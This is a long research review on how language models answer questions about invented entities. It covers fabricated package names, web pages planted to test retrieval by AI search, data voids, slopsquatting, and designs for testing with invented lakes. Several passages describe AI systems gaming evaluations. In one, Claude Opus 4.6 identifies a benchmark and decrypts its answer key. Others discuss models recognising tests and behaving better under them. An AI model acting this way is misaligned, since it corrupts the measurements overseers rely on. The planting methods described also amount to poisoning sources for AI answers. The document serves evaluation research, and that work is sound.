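Signal detection shows why the two explanations are hard to separate here. If an attempt at a control counts as a hit and a fabrication as a false alarm, a model that refuses none of the 91 controls has an observed hit rate (H) of 100%, but its true rate could be as low as about 97%. At 97%, d′ would be about 0.6 for CodeLlama 7B and 2.2 for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, which fabricated in 37% of its replies. These are lower limits, and the data don't provide upper limits. Harder controls, such as real packages that hardly anyone uses,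 would probably produce some wrongful refusals and make the estimates more informative.

In 19% of the fabrications, the model said that the package might not exist or the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway, which suggests that it had detected a problem. The share was 29% for the three models that fabricated least and 4% for the two oldest. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models learn to notice a suspect request before they learn to refuse it. This is speculative, since they compared different models rather than following one through training. The judge's labels for the type of fabrication also matched people's labels only 67% of the time.

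The fabrication rate also varied with the wording of the request. It was 64% when the request asked for an example for internal documentation and 43% when the user claimed to be learning the programming language. Each request appeared in only one wording, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the requests, but adjusting for the type of request did not change the order. Whether a package exists does not depend on who is asking, so some of the difference probably comes from the models' readiness to comply.

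Larger models did much better on mathematical and other theoretical impossibilities, but less so on things that merely did not exist. These are the percentages of replies that contained fabrications:

| Size of model | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible but non-existent things | Non-existent JavaScript and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion weights | 84 | 88 | 100 |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49 | 71 | 90 |
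| 80 billion or more | 32 | 61 | 85 |

A model can reject an impossible algorithm because it has learned a theorem that rules it out, but no theorem rules out a package called dotenv-vault-lite. A model also can't know every small package that programmers have published, so an unfamiliar name is only weak evidence that the package does not exist. The model could still say that it does not recognise the name and suggest checking the registry, but DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, gave instructions for installing and configuring the package. Of the 17 models, 16 treated the invented package as real. Such errors can be dangerous because an attacker can publish malicious code under a name that models tend to invent.

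The models fabricated much less often when a name was visibly wrong. They did so in 14% of replies about misspelled names of real packages, compared with 94% for correctly spelled but non-existent JavaScript packages. A test of mostly odd-looking names would therefore overstate a model's knowledge of its limits.

The controls also show why a tester should check claims about real things. About 5% of the replies to satisfiable requests contained fabrications. In one case, a model recognised the real package jose but called a function that the package does not have.

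### Reasoning training

AbstentionBench, by Kirichenko and colleagues, tests models on many kinds of unanswerable question. Jung and Gonen cite its finding that training a model to reason makes it worse at abstaining. If this happens because such models learn to attempt every problem, the training might shift their criterion for answering without changing their sensitivity to whether a question is answerable. A loss of sensitivity could also reduce abstention on unanswerable questions, so distinguishing the two explanations would require comparing a model's replies to both answerable and unanswerable questions before and after the training.

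The programming study also gives reason to doubt that models learn when to refuse through reasoning training. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B, a reasoning model, fabricated in 68% of its replies to impossible requests, compared with 37% for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, which is the same size but had no reasoning training. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

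MiniMax-M3, which also reasons before it answers, had the lowest fabrication rate of the 17 models, but on 28 of the 361 requests it reached its 16,384-token limit without giving an answer. Eight of those requests were satisfiable controls. Dasu and colleagues did not count these eight as wrongful refusals, so the model's wrongful refusal score remained zero even though users would have received no answer. When the researchers raised the limit to 131,072 tokens, 23 of the 28 attempts finished and five still produced no answer.

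## Planting invented entities on the open web

A model that has never encountered an invented package or lake can only decline to describe it or make something up. Once somebody publishes a page about the invention, a model with web search can also repeat the page. If a researcher publishes a page saying that Lake Veskarrow is 173 metres deep and a user asks a chatbot for the lake's depth, the search will find that page and nothing to contradict it.

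An answer of 173 metres is then evidence about source selection, not about memorization or fabrication. Source selection covers which pages a system finds, which it relies on and how it describes them to the user. A ranking program usually scores the pages that a search returns, and the language model writes its answer from those that remain (Liu, Hong and colleagues, *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, 2026). A good answer about Lake Veskarrow would report that a single website gives a depth of 173 metres and that no other source mentions the lake.

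A data void is a search term for which little or no reliable material exists. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd, who first described the problem, gave the example of the 2017 mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas. People who searched for the town's name found false claims blaming left-wing groups before officials had released any information. Users of an ordinary search engine can at least see that the results are a few obscure pages. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* that a chatbot's fluent answer can hide this.

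An invented entity is automatically a data void. The false information reaches the model through a search, as Reddit's test post probably did, rather than through the user's question, which is how the invented blood tests reached it.

### Bixonimania

The best-known experiment of this kind involved bixonimania, a non-existent condition in which blue light from screens supposedly makes the eyes sore and darkens the skin around them. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented it with her team. Chris Stokel-Walker reported the experiment in Nature in April 2026. The order of events turns out to matter:

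| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | Two blog posts about bixonimania appear on the website Medium |
| 13 April 2024 | Chatbots are already describing it as a real condition |
| 26 April 2024 | The team posts a fake paper on a preprint server, which hosts studies that have not been peer reviewed |
| 6 May 2024 | The team posts a second fake paper |

According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" in April 2024. Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit it.

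Chatbots were repeating the fabricated disease 13 days before the first fake paper about it appeared, when its only known source was blog posts no more than about six weeks old. Developers usually stop collecting training data months before they release a model, so these models are very unlikely to have been trained on the posts. Most likely, the systems found them by searching the web. The usual account is that the fake papers fooled the chatbots. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease*, an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, mentions only the papers and attributes the false information partly to the chatbots' training data.

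In a Scientific American podcast interview, *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said she had originally wanted to trace a piece of text from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages that developers use for training, into a model's answers. She had expected a few blog posts to be too few to have a noticeable effect. The first answers provide almost no evidence about training, although some later ones may have come from models trained on the posts or papers.

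The papers contain joking clues that they are fake. The lead author's name translates roughly as "the lying loser", the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and one paper includes the sentence "This entire paper is made up." The chatbots that answered on 13 April could not have seen these clues, because the papers were not yet online. Later answers may have drawn on the papers. If so, ignoring such a plain statement was a serious failure, unless the search tool gave the model only an extract that left it out.

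The experiment lacked several controls. The team could have asked about bixonimania before posting anything, about a second invented disease that it never published, and about a real condition with equally little written about it. Repeating the questions with web search turned off would have tested the retrieval explanation directly. Gemini's mention of blue light is some evidence that it had found the posts, since the word "bixonimania" doesn't suggest a cause. That evidence would be much weaker if the user had mentioned blue light first.

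Some of the answers came from questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light, and others from questions that named the disease. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It mentioned bixonimania only after she had ruled out other causes and said she spent a lot of time in front of screens. Someone who asked only about sore eyes was therefore much less likely to be told about the disease than someone who asked about it by name.

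Chatbots' answers kept varying up to 2026, but the later ones are harder to interpret because bixonimania now has its own Wikipedia page. A chatbot that correctly calls it a hoax may just have retrieved a page exposing it.

People also accepted the disease as real. An article in a peer-reviewed journal cited the fake research and described bixonimania as an emerging condition of the skin around the eyes. The journal later retracted the article. The writers had probably not read the research they cited. Osmanovic Thunström believes that the article made chatbots more inclined to treat the disease as real. This is plausible, but she does not compare their answers before and after the article appeared.

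### An invented protocol with markers

Two studies from October 2026 used stronger designs. Liu and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, tested ten AI search services, including ChatGPT, Perplexity, Google AI and the Chinese services Doubao and DeepSeek. They invented the Cactus Gravity Protocol, which supposedly reduced cavitation (the formation of vapour bubbles) in spacecraft fuel tanks by 94.7%. The markers included that figure and the name of a non-existent institute.

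Before publishing anything, the researchers asked all ten services about the protocol. They required that fewer than 5% of the services give any specific information about it, which meant that none of the ten could. They then published an article about the protocol on each of nine platforms and questioned every service daily for a week.

Eight of the ten services cited at least one of the articles within seven days. Six of them also repeated a marker, a detail showing that the article's text had shaped the answer. The other two linked to the articles without repeating any markers.

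The researchers planted two other topics in the same way. One was a made-up report in the existing debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, and the other was a non-existent keyboard. Both had much less effect:

| Topic | Services that cited it | Responses citing an article | Responses with a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented protocol | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
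| Opinion on programmers | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

The percentages include a service's responses only from the day it first cited an article on that topic, so they leave out services that never cited one. Of all 1,004 responses over the week, 17.5% cited a planted article and 7.5% contained a marker. If a third of the responses were about the protocol, as the design implies, about 39% of the protocol responses cited an article and about 20% contained a marker.

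Many people had already written about AI and programmers, and their work may have displaced the planted report. No one had written about the invented keyboard, but some of the questions were requests for comparisons or buying advice, which a service could answer with real keyboards. Liu and colleagues caution that the topics differed in several ways, so the study cannot isolate the cause.

They also repeated the experiment with ten more inventions, including a theme park, a television show and a stall selling soymilk at midnight, using three posts for each instead of nine. Nine of the ten appeared in at least one service's answers. Between zero and eight services cited each invention, with a median of five. Of 2,100 responses, 32.4% cited a planted post and 28.8% contained a marker. Because the 32.4% covers every response, the fair comparison is with 39%, not with the protocol result that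 is about twice as high. The one invention that never appeared was an aroma storage box, whose name the services seem to have misread.

These results came from favourable conditions, because the researchers published on platforms that the services already cited often. In a separate comparison, they put matched articles on sites that the services rarely or never cited. The most successful of these sites became visible only after 20 posts, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog produced no citation within a week. A page about Lake Veskarrow on the researcher's own website might therefore never appear in an answer. Its absence would not show that a system had rated it unreliable, because the search may never have found it.

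### Stored copies and unread pages

Eleven days after publication, Liu and colleagues deleted all the articles from the main experiment. For the remaining four days of the test, Doubao kept citing the deleted articles about the protocol, and several other services kept citing planted articles at a low rate. A system's answers can thus depend on pages that are no longer online.

In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) observed this more directly. They put several unguessable codes on each test page and logged every request to their server. After asking a service about one code, they asked about another that had not appeared in the first answer. If the service gave the second code without requesting the page again, it must have kept a copy. Services from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all kept copies, and their answers could reflect the old version of a page for anywhere from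 about 30 minutes to more than a day after it changed.

A code that appears in an answer is also firm evidence of retrieval, since a new random code cannot be in a model's weights. A missing code is harder to interpret. None of the services read text that appears only when a browser runs a page's JavaScript, and xAI's service read only the first half-megabyte of a page. A page that failed to load once could also stay out of answers after its owner had fixed it. A researcher who finds no code in an answer should check the server's log before concluding that the system rejected the page.

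### Fifty-six data voids

Guerra and colleagues, at New York University Abu Dhabi, tested a wider range of inventions by making 56 web pages, one for each, on business, health, law, politics and technology. On one page, they claimed that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were all painted red, and credited the explanation to an invented study and a Professor Benji Nato.

Twenty-five days after the pages went online, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each topic in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, which gave nine responses per page and 504 in all. They counted a response as a success if it cited the planted page, used the page's content without citing it, or only listed the page as a source. Of the 504 responses, 156 (31%) were successes, including eight of the nine for the red-aircraft page.

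The study's results for individual pages can be added up by the kind of void:

| Kind of planted page | Pages | Successful responses |
|---|---|---|
| False claim attached to a news event | 10 | 44 of 90 (49%) |
| Newly coined term | 11 | 33 of 99 (33%) |
| Outdated term with a new meaning | 12 | 31 of 108 (29%) |
| New name for a familiar concept | 12 | 29 of 108 (27%) |
| Conspiracy theory behind a loaded question | 11 | 19 of 99 (19%) |

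The coined terms most resemble Lake Veskarrow. They include the "Mandate Skew Index", supposedly a measure of the gap between a party's share of the vote and its power. Pages about news events did best, perhaps because search systems favour recent material. The loaded questions may have triggered safeguards, but the study did not test either explanation.

The overall figure of 31% depends on the mix of sites the researchers used. Pages on a long-established website succeeded in 56% of responses, and pages on new sites that the researchers had submitted to Google succeeded in 29%. Pages on new sites left for search engines to discover never succeeded. The researchers could not see whether AI companies' crawlers had visited the new sites, so these pages may have failed because no AI system found them.

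The user's tone made no statistically significant difference. Planted pages succeeded in 34% of responses to excited questions, 31% to neutral ones and 28% to sceptical ones. They succeeded somewhat more often, in 38% to 39% of responses depending on the system, when neutral questions included more of the planted page's vocabulary.

A response that cites a planted page may still handle it well, for instance by pointing out that no other source supports the claim. Guerra and colleagues therefore checked the 149 responses that cited or used planted content for any warning or expression of doubt. Forty of them (26.8%) contained one. The other 109, about 22% of all 504 responses, passed on planted content without any warning.

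The question's tone mattered more here. Warnings appeared in 41% of such responses to sceptical questions and 16% of those to neutral ones. Someone who asks a neutral question about an unfamiliar term is the least likely to learn that the answer relies on one unknown website.

For a baseline, the researchers asked ChatGPT neutral questions about only 23 of the 56 topics before the pages went online, and did not ask the other two systems, Gemini and Sonar Pro. ChatGPT denied 17 of the claims and related the other six to something real, making unsupported statements in three of those six. The citations need no baseline, because a response cannot cite a page that does not exist yet. But without baseline answers from Gemini and Sonar Pro, it is unclear how often a planted page replaced a correct denial and how often it replaced a fabrication.

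The nine responses about each page are also related, so the 504 responses provide much less information than 504 independent ones would. The researchers allowed for this in their statistics and found large differences between topics that were not explained by the kind of void, the website or the other factors they measured.

### Fifty thousand unverified statistics

Metehan Yesilyurt, who studies visibility in AI answers, ran a much looser and far larger experiment. In March 2026 he had GPT-4.1 generate about 50,000 pages of statistics on online marketing, e-commerce and web technology in 200 countries, and he published them without checking any of the figures. The subjects were real, so some of the figures could be right by chance.

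*Erfundene Zahlen, und ChatGPT zitierte sie* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that seven months later, an academic paper, a Qatari financial group's investment research and an Indian business publication had cited figures from the site. ChatGPT opened pages on the site about 72,000 times in 30 days while answering questions, even though the site had almost disappeared from Google's results after two updates. Yesilyurt calls the process "citation laundering", because each new citation makes a figure look more trustworthy.

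There are good reasons for caution about this account. Yesilyurt works for Peec AI, a marketing firm whose customers want to appear in AI answers, and his article ends with advice on getting statistics cited. The measurements come from his own tools, and he does not identify the academic paper or the financial group. *I Built a 60,000-Page AI Website for $10* (Yesilyurt, 2026), a post from March, also gives more pages and a much lower cost than the roughly $50 in the later account. The 72,000 visits show that ChatGPT opened the pages, but not how often it repeated a figure or whether the people who cited the figures had found them through ChatGPT.

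### Weighing the harm

Publishing a false entity can mislead people who never agreed to take part in an experiment. Dictionary-makers could assume that hardly anyone would look up an invented word, but a chatbot may suggest bixonimania to someone who has only described their symptoms. The OECD database classes the chatbots' repetition of the invented disease as an incident that harmed health, because it could cause anxiety or inappropriate treatment. The entry does not identify anyone who was harmed, and the OECD says the entry does not represent its official views.

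The case for such experiments is that researchers have no equally good way to study source selection. They seldom know who first made an ordinary false claim, when it went online or which pages copied it, but they know all of this in advance when they plant the claim themselves. The technique is also already for sale. Liu and colleagues paid a vendor $14 to promote an invented imaging method, and the vendor published 13 posts within half an hour. An hour after that, Doubao cited one of them and repeated the markers. A single purchase doesn't show how often such services succeed, but it suggests that keeping the research secret would protect few people.

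An experiment's risk of harm depends largely on its subject. Osmanovic Thunström consulted doctors and patients to make bixonimania as harmless as possible, and a medical example suited her purpose of teaching medical students. The fake papers are harder to justify than the blog posts. Chatbots were repeating claims about the disease before the papers existed, and the papers led to a false citation in a medical journal. The papers tested whether readers would notice an open admission of fakery, but a paper about an imaginary fuel-tank protocol could have tested that too.

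Liu and colleagues ruled out claims about health, finance, politics and public safety, and Guerra and colleagues rejected proposals that might have encouraged harmful treatments or existing conspiracy theories. Neither team fully followed its own rules. For their comparison of publishing platforms, Liu and colleagues planted claims about real travel destinations, including pollution above a health threshold and a risk of toxic gas, although they say they avoided claims about safety. Guerra and colleagues kept a page suggesting that audits of election technology enable hidden vote manipulation. It appeared in none of the responses, but it resembles rumours that already circulate. Unlike claims about an invented lake, false claims about real places and elections can damage people's livelihoods or their trust in a vote.

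Guerra and colleagues took all their pages offline afterwards. Liu and colleagues deleted the posts they controlled within four weeks of each phase, but could only request the removal of the vendor's 13 posts. They also watched for copies, asked the ten services about the topics again and reported their findings to all ten, six of which acknowledged them. Yesilyurt's site is still online, though it now carries a notice.

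Liu and colleagues are withholding the templates they used to write their articles. Guerra and colleagues published their code, their planted pages and the instructions they gave ChatGPT for writing the pages, which makes their study easier to check and easier to imitate.

After a planted page is deleted, stored copies may continue to supply answers for days, and a crawler may already have collected the page for training. GPTBot, the crawler that OpenAI uses to gather training data, made more than 29,000 requests to Yesilyurt's site in its first 12 hours. If any of those pages entered a training dataset, adding a notice or taking the site down would not remove them.

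## Keeping an invented entity valid as a test

If a crawler collects a page about an invented lake, any model trained on that page has encountered the lake's name, so researchers can't use the name to test how that model handles unfamiliar things. An unplanted entity such as Lake Ombrieth is a valid test only while no real lake has its name and nobody has written about it, neither of which a researcher can fully confirm.

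### Checking that a name is unused

A researcher can search for Lake Ombrieth and find nothing, as Jung and Gonen did for their invented names, but nobody can prove that the lake doesn't exist.

Software packages should be an easier case, because anyone can check whether a name is taken in the public registries, PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Even so, Churilov (2026) initially misjudged many names in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*. He gave five models about 40,000 programming questions each and collected the package names they gave that did not appear on lists from 2025. When he checked 2,464 of those names against the live registries in November 2026, 161 belonged to packages that had already existed when the models named them. He had also removed 54 names that turned out to be correct, because a Python package and the module inside it can have different names.

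The new check used two sources for each registry and ran in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. Churilov counted a name as absent only if every response agreed, and he treated a server error as unknown. He also compared the date of each package with the date of the model's answer, so that a fabricated name still counted as fabricated if somebody later published a package under it.

A model can also hallucinate a name that is already in a registry. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the package names that small models hallucinated already existed on PyPI, as lookalikes or low-quality packages with plausible names. Churilov's rule would count these as existing packages, so a tester has to decide whether such names count as hallucinations before looking at the answers.

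No registry lists every lake or every person, so a search for those can miss much more.

### Names that language models keep choosing

If a researcher asked a chatbot to invent a discoverer for Lake Veskarrow, the name would be far from random. In 2026 the software engineer Daniel May noticed that chatbots, when asked for a story, often wrote about a man called Elias Thorne, usually a lighthouse keeper or clockmaker. According to 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* (2026), May found that people had not searched Google for the name until late 2025.

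For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) had four models from different developers write 20,000 stories in response to plain requests such as "Write a story". The name "Elias" appeared in 26.5% of the stories and the word "lighthouse" in 51.2%. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the stories as in contemporary novels.

The name was not common in training data either. Hamilton and Mimno searched the training data of OLMo 3, an open model, and found that only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories from its later training stages contained any of the 11 most typical words. They speculate that developers steered models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which gave the few remaining "safe" stories a large influence. Whatever the cause, a researcher can't identify the names a model tends to produce just by counting names in ordinary text.

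Gizmodo reports that Elias Thorne, a character name in chatbots' stories, now also appears as the artist on music tracks and as the author of books, including a handbook on alternative cancer treatments.

Models also favour certain combinations of names. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, a preprint from Samsung and the University of Warsaw, asked models to invent experts. Asked for one expert, Claude Sonnet 4 named Elena Vasquez in about two-thirds of its responses, and Gemini 2.5 Flash named Aris Thorne in 93%. Asked for two, Claude Sonnet 4 named both Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen in 23% of responses. That result alone is weak evidence that the names are linked, because Vasquez appeared in 60% of responses and Chen in 30%, so independent choices would have produced the pair 18% of the time. But across all nine versions of Claude, the pair appeared in 26 of 270 responses,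 about twice as often as expected if the names were chosen independently. A tester who used both names as markers could not treat them as independent and multiply their likelihood ratios.

These names have also reached scholarly databases. Brzozowski and Chung searched Zenodo, a research repository run by CERN, for two journals that do not exist and found 1,655 papers attributed to them. The papers carried publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but 99% of them were registered in March and April 2026. The most frequent author was Elena Vasquez, with 77 papers, although the researchers had not searched for that name. None of these papers had reached Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, by May 2026, but Semantic Scholar did list two papers by Elara Voss, a name that GPT models often generate. Brzozowski and Chung can't rule out that some of the names they classify as invented belong to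 real researchers.

If the page about Lake Veskarrow credited its discovery to Elena Vasquez, a model never trained on the page might name her anyway, and a web search could find publications attributed to her.

Two models can also invent the same name without either having copied the other. Churilov found 104 non-existent package names that all five models he tested, from four companies, had produced. The pair with the largest overlap, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, shared 344 of the 1,005 names that at least one of them invented. Both models may have learned from the same misleading tutorials, or they may form names in similar ways. Churilov could not distinguish between these explanations, and neither requires one model to have been trained on the other's output.

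Asking a chatbot for a more unusual name may not help much. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) found in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* that telling models what to avoid and changing the randomness of their output did little to make their stories more varied. They compared whole stories rather than names, but their result is a good reason to choose names at random instead.

The favourite names also change between versions. Elena Vasquez appeared in 66% of single-expert responses from Claude Sonnet 4 but 6% from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Brzozowski and Chung attribute the fall to deliberate suppression, though other changes in training could also explain it. Either way, a chance rate measured on one model may be badly wrong for its successor.

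### After a test is published

Publishing a paper that says Lake Ombrieth does not exist still plants the name where later models may be trained on it. A model trained on the paper may correctly call the lake an invention, but that answer shows memorization rather than an ability to recognise unfamiliar names. The same model might still make up a depth for a newly invented lake. Bixonimania has the same problem now that it has a Wikipedia page.

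*PHANTOMBENCH* will have this problem too. If its names spread online, they would fail its own test of non-existence when checked against a newer collection of text. Jung and Gonen therefore designed their program to generate new names from any list of real ones, so testers don't have to rely on a fixed set.

A model with web search can find a published test without having been trained on it. BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web-research questions, stores its answers online in encrypted form. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 noted a question's unusual structure, identified the benchmark, found the password in public code and decrypted all 1,266 answers. The case shows that encryption does not protect answers if the password is also online. Anthropic later flagged 11 problems that a multi-agent version had solved in unintended ways. When Anthropic reran those problems without the leaks,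 the system still solved eight, so the overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

Private lists can also become public by accident. Churilov meant to withhold his list of names that all the models invented, because attackers could use it. But he left it in a public repository from 30 April to 7 November 2026, and another user's copy is still online.

### Invented names that become real

Agloe stopped working as a trap once a real business used its name. An invented software package can likewise become real if someone registers its name. Security researchers call it slopsquatting when attackers deliberately register names that AI models invent.

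In Churilov's study, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages each model mentioned did not exist. He cites an average of 5.2% for commercial models from 2024. Of the 2,282 different names that did not exist when the models produced them, 25 (1.1%) had been registered within about six months. At least one of those packages contained malware. Separately, the models suggested at least 23 names whose packages had contained malware before the registries removed them.

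The accidental leak let Churilov test whether publishing such names attracts registrations. People registered 1 of the 104 published names (1.0%) and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones (1.1%). He found no sign that publication affected registrations, but the comparison could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10.5%. The list had also been downloaded only 20 times from the archive that held it.

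If the same rate applied to a test with 1,000 invented package names, about 11 would become real within six months. Names chosen at random may be registered less often than names that models suggest to programmers. An invented lake is even less likely to come to match a real one, though a novelist or a holiday resort could adopt its name.

Dasu and colleagues separate absolute hallucinations, which contradict something true at all times, from relative ones, which are false now but could become true. An invented package can stop working as a test if someone publishes a real one under that name. A request that a theorem rules out stays impossible, so it is more durable, but it doesn't test whether a model recognises when a name is unfamiliar.

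### When a model suspects a test

A model might also treat Lake Ombrieth differently if it recognised the question as a test. No published study seems to have measured how often models recognise tests that use invented entities, or how this affects their answers. The existing evidence comes from other kinds of test.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models conversation transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, well above chance. The researchers treat these results as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked. None of the 29 benchmarks in EvalDetectBench was designed around invented entities.

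Li and colleagues cite the closest case to a planted entity, which dates from 2024. During a retrieval test, Claude 3 Opus speculated that planted text had been "inserted as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". That text stood out, but a well-disguised invention might not.

A model can behave differently when it recognises a test. According to Anthropic's technical report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, quoted in Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, the model recognised many tests of its alignment and then generally behaved unusually well. If a model did the same with questions about Lake Ombrieth, it would abstain more often in the test than in ordinary use, and the measured fabrication rate would be too low.

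Invented names might lead a model to recognise that it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, discusses internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that became more prominent during alignment training. Those associated with test awareness included features for fake or suspicious content and for fictional content. It is unknown whether a name like Ombrieth activates them.

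A model may recognize a test without saying so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the internal activity of six models distinguished tests from ordinary use, but more than 93.9% of each model's 3,000 responses contained no sign that it suspected a test. It is also unclear how much a model's remarks about being tested affect its behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing such remarks had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. It cites another suggesting that what models learn about tests in training can make them behave more safely even if they never mention it.

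The way a tester asks can reveal the test. The Decoder reported that in a 2025 study, a control question was sometimes enough for a model to identify a test, though models also guessed "test" too often. Someone who asks about forty obscure lakes in one conversation is plainly running a test. A tester could instead mention one lake per conversation, within an ordinary request such as planning a walking holiday, and compare the answers with those to bare questions. If the model fabricates more in the ordinary requests, one possible cause is that the bare questions were recognizable as a test. Another is that the ordinary requests assume the lake exists, so the bare questions should assume it too.

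### A full procedure for the invented lakes

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether new models learn from planted pages about invented lakes, and how they answer questions about invented lakes that nobody has described. One lake of each kind is too few, so the researcher starts with forty lakes.

**A simple program can choose the names and markers at random.** It joins syllables to make the names, and 40 beginnings, 40 middles and 40 endings give 64,000 possible names. It draws each lake's depth, discoverer and year separately from long lists. Because no language model takes part, a match can't come from the researcher having used a name that models tend to produce. However, the names may sound less natural than those of real lakes, which would make them easier to reject.

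The researcher searches map databases and search engines for several spellings of each name, on two different days, and records every search. A failed search counts as unknown, and the researcher replaces any name that turns up with a newly drawn one. This removes documented namesakes but could miss a lake known only to locals. One such lake among twenty unplanted ones could change the fabrication rate by at most five percentage points.

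A random draw decides which twenty lakes get web pages. The other twenty are their unplanted twins, with pages written to the same pattern but kept private. If a model gives the right depths for the planted lakes and does no better than chance on the twins, a general ability to guess such depths can't explain the difference. The random draw also makes the rank test valid for models whose probabilities are available. A correct depth still doesn't show whether the model learned it from the original page or from a copy.

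Before publishing the pages, the researcher records all forty lakes, their markers, the result of the draw, the questions and the scoring rules in a file. The researcher then uses a standard program to compute a hash of the file, a value that would change if anyone altered the contents. The researcher gives the hash to an independent person who can confirm the date, and keeps the file private. The file should include a long random string so that outsiders can't test guesses about its contents against the hash.

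Churilov did much of this for his check of the registries. He fixed a plan in advance, published its hash and logged 20 later changes with reasons. But the dates came from a repository he controlled, so readers have to take his word for them. A sealed record stops the researcher from choosing markers or scoring rules to fit the answers, but it can't prevent a leak or reveal that the researcher sealed several records and disclosed only the most successful.

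The researcher also asks about twenty real but obscure lakes whose depths are reliably documented, using exactly the same wording, as *HalluHard* (2026) did for its fabricated and obscure items. These controls show whether a model is simply cautious and declines questions about real lakes too. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), which asks about real entities, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions. The comparison is imperfect because the researcher usually can't see how often a real lake appeared in the training data.

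A researcher can test an AI system before and after publishing pages about the invented entity. The earlier answers show how often the system produces the planted details by chance. Once the pages are online, comparing answers with search off and on separates what the system learned in training from what it retrieved, and the server's log helps to show which services fetched a page. The researcher still has to trust that the provider's switch turns search off and that the provider doesn't train on the questions.

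Researchers also need to repeat the controls for every new model. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered without search, and gave more right and more wrong answers. Controls run on Mythos 5 would therefore overstate how often Mythos 5.1 abstains.

**Ask repeatedly, but count lakes.** Asking each question twenty times in separate conversations shows whether an answer is stable or a single lucky guess. But replies about the same lake are not independent. If r is the correlation between them, then:

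effective number of replies = (lakes × replies per lake) ÷ (1 + (replies per lake − 1) × r)

With twenty lakes, twenty replies per lake and a correlation of 0.5 between replies about the same lake, the 400 replies carry about as much information as 38 independent ones. Collecting 100 replies per lake raises that only to about 40, while doubling the number of lakes instead raises it to about 76. Repetition reduces the effect of chance in individual answers but can't make up for having too few lakes.

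After publishing the results, the researcher retires all forty invented lake names and draws new ones with the same program. An older model, trained before anyone published the first set, should fabricate about equally often on the unplanted lakes in both sets. If it does, but a newer model fabricates on 10% of the old ones and 35% of the new ones, the newer model has probably learned that the old ones are invented. The 35% is then the better estimate of how often it fabricates about unfamiliar lakes. Even the new set may become easier over time if models learn the style of the program's names. Changing the syllables would reduce that risk but make the new results harder to compare with the old ones.
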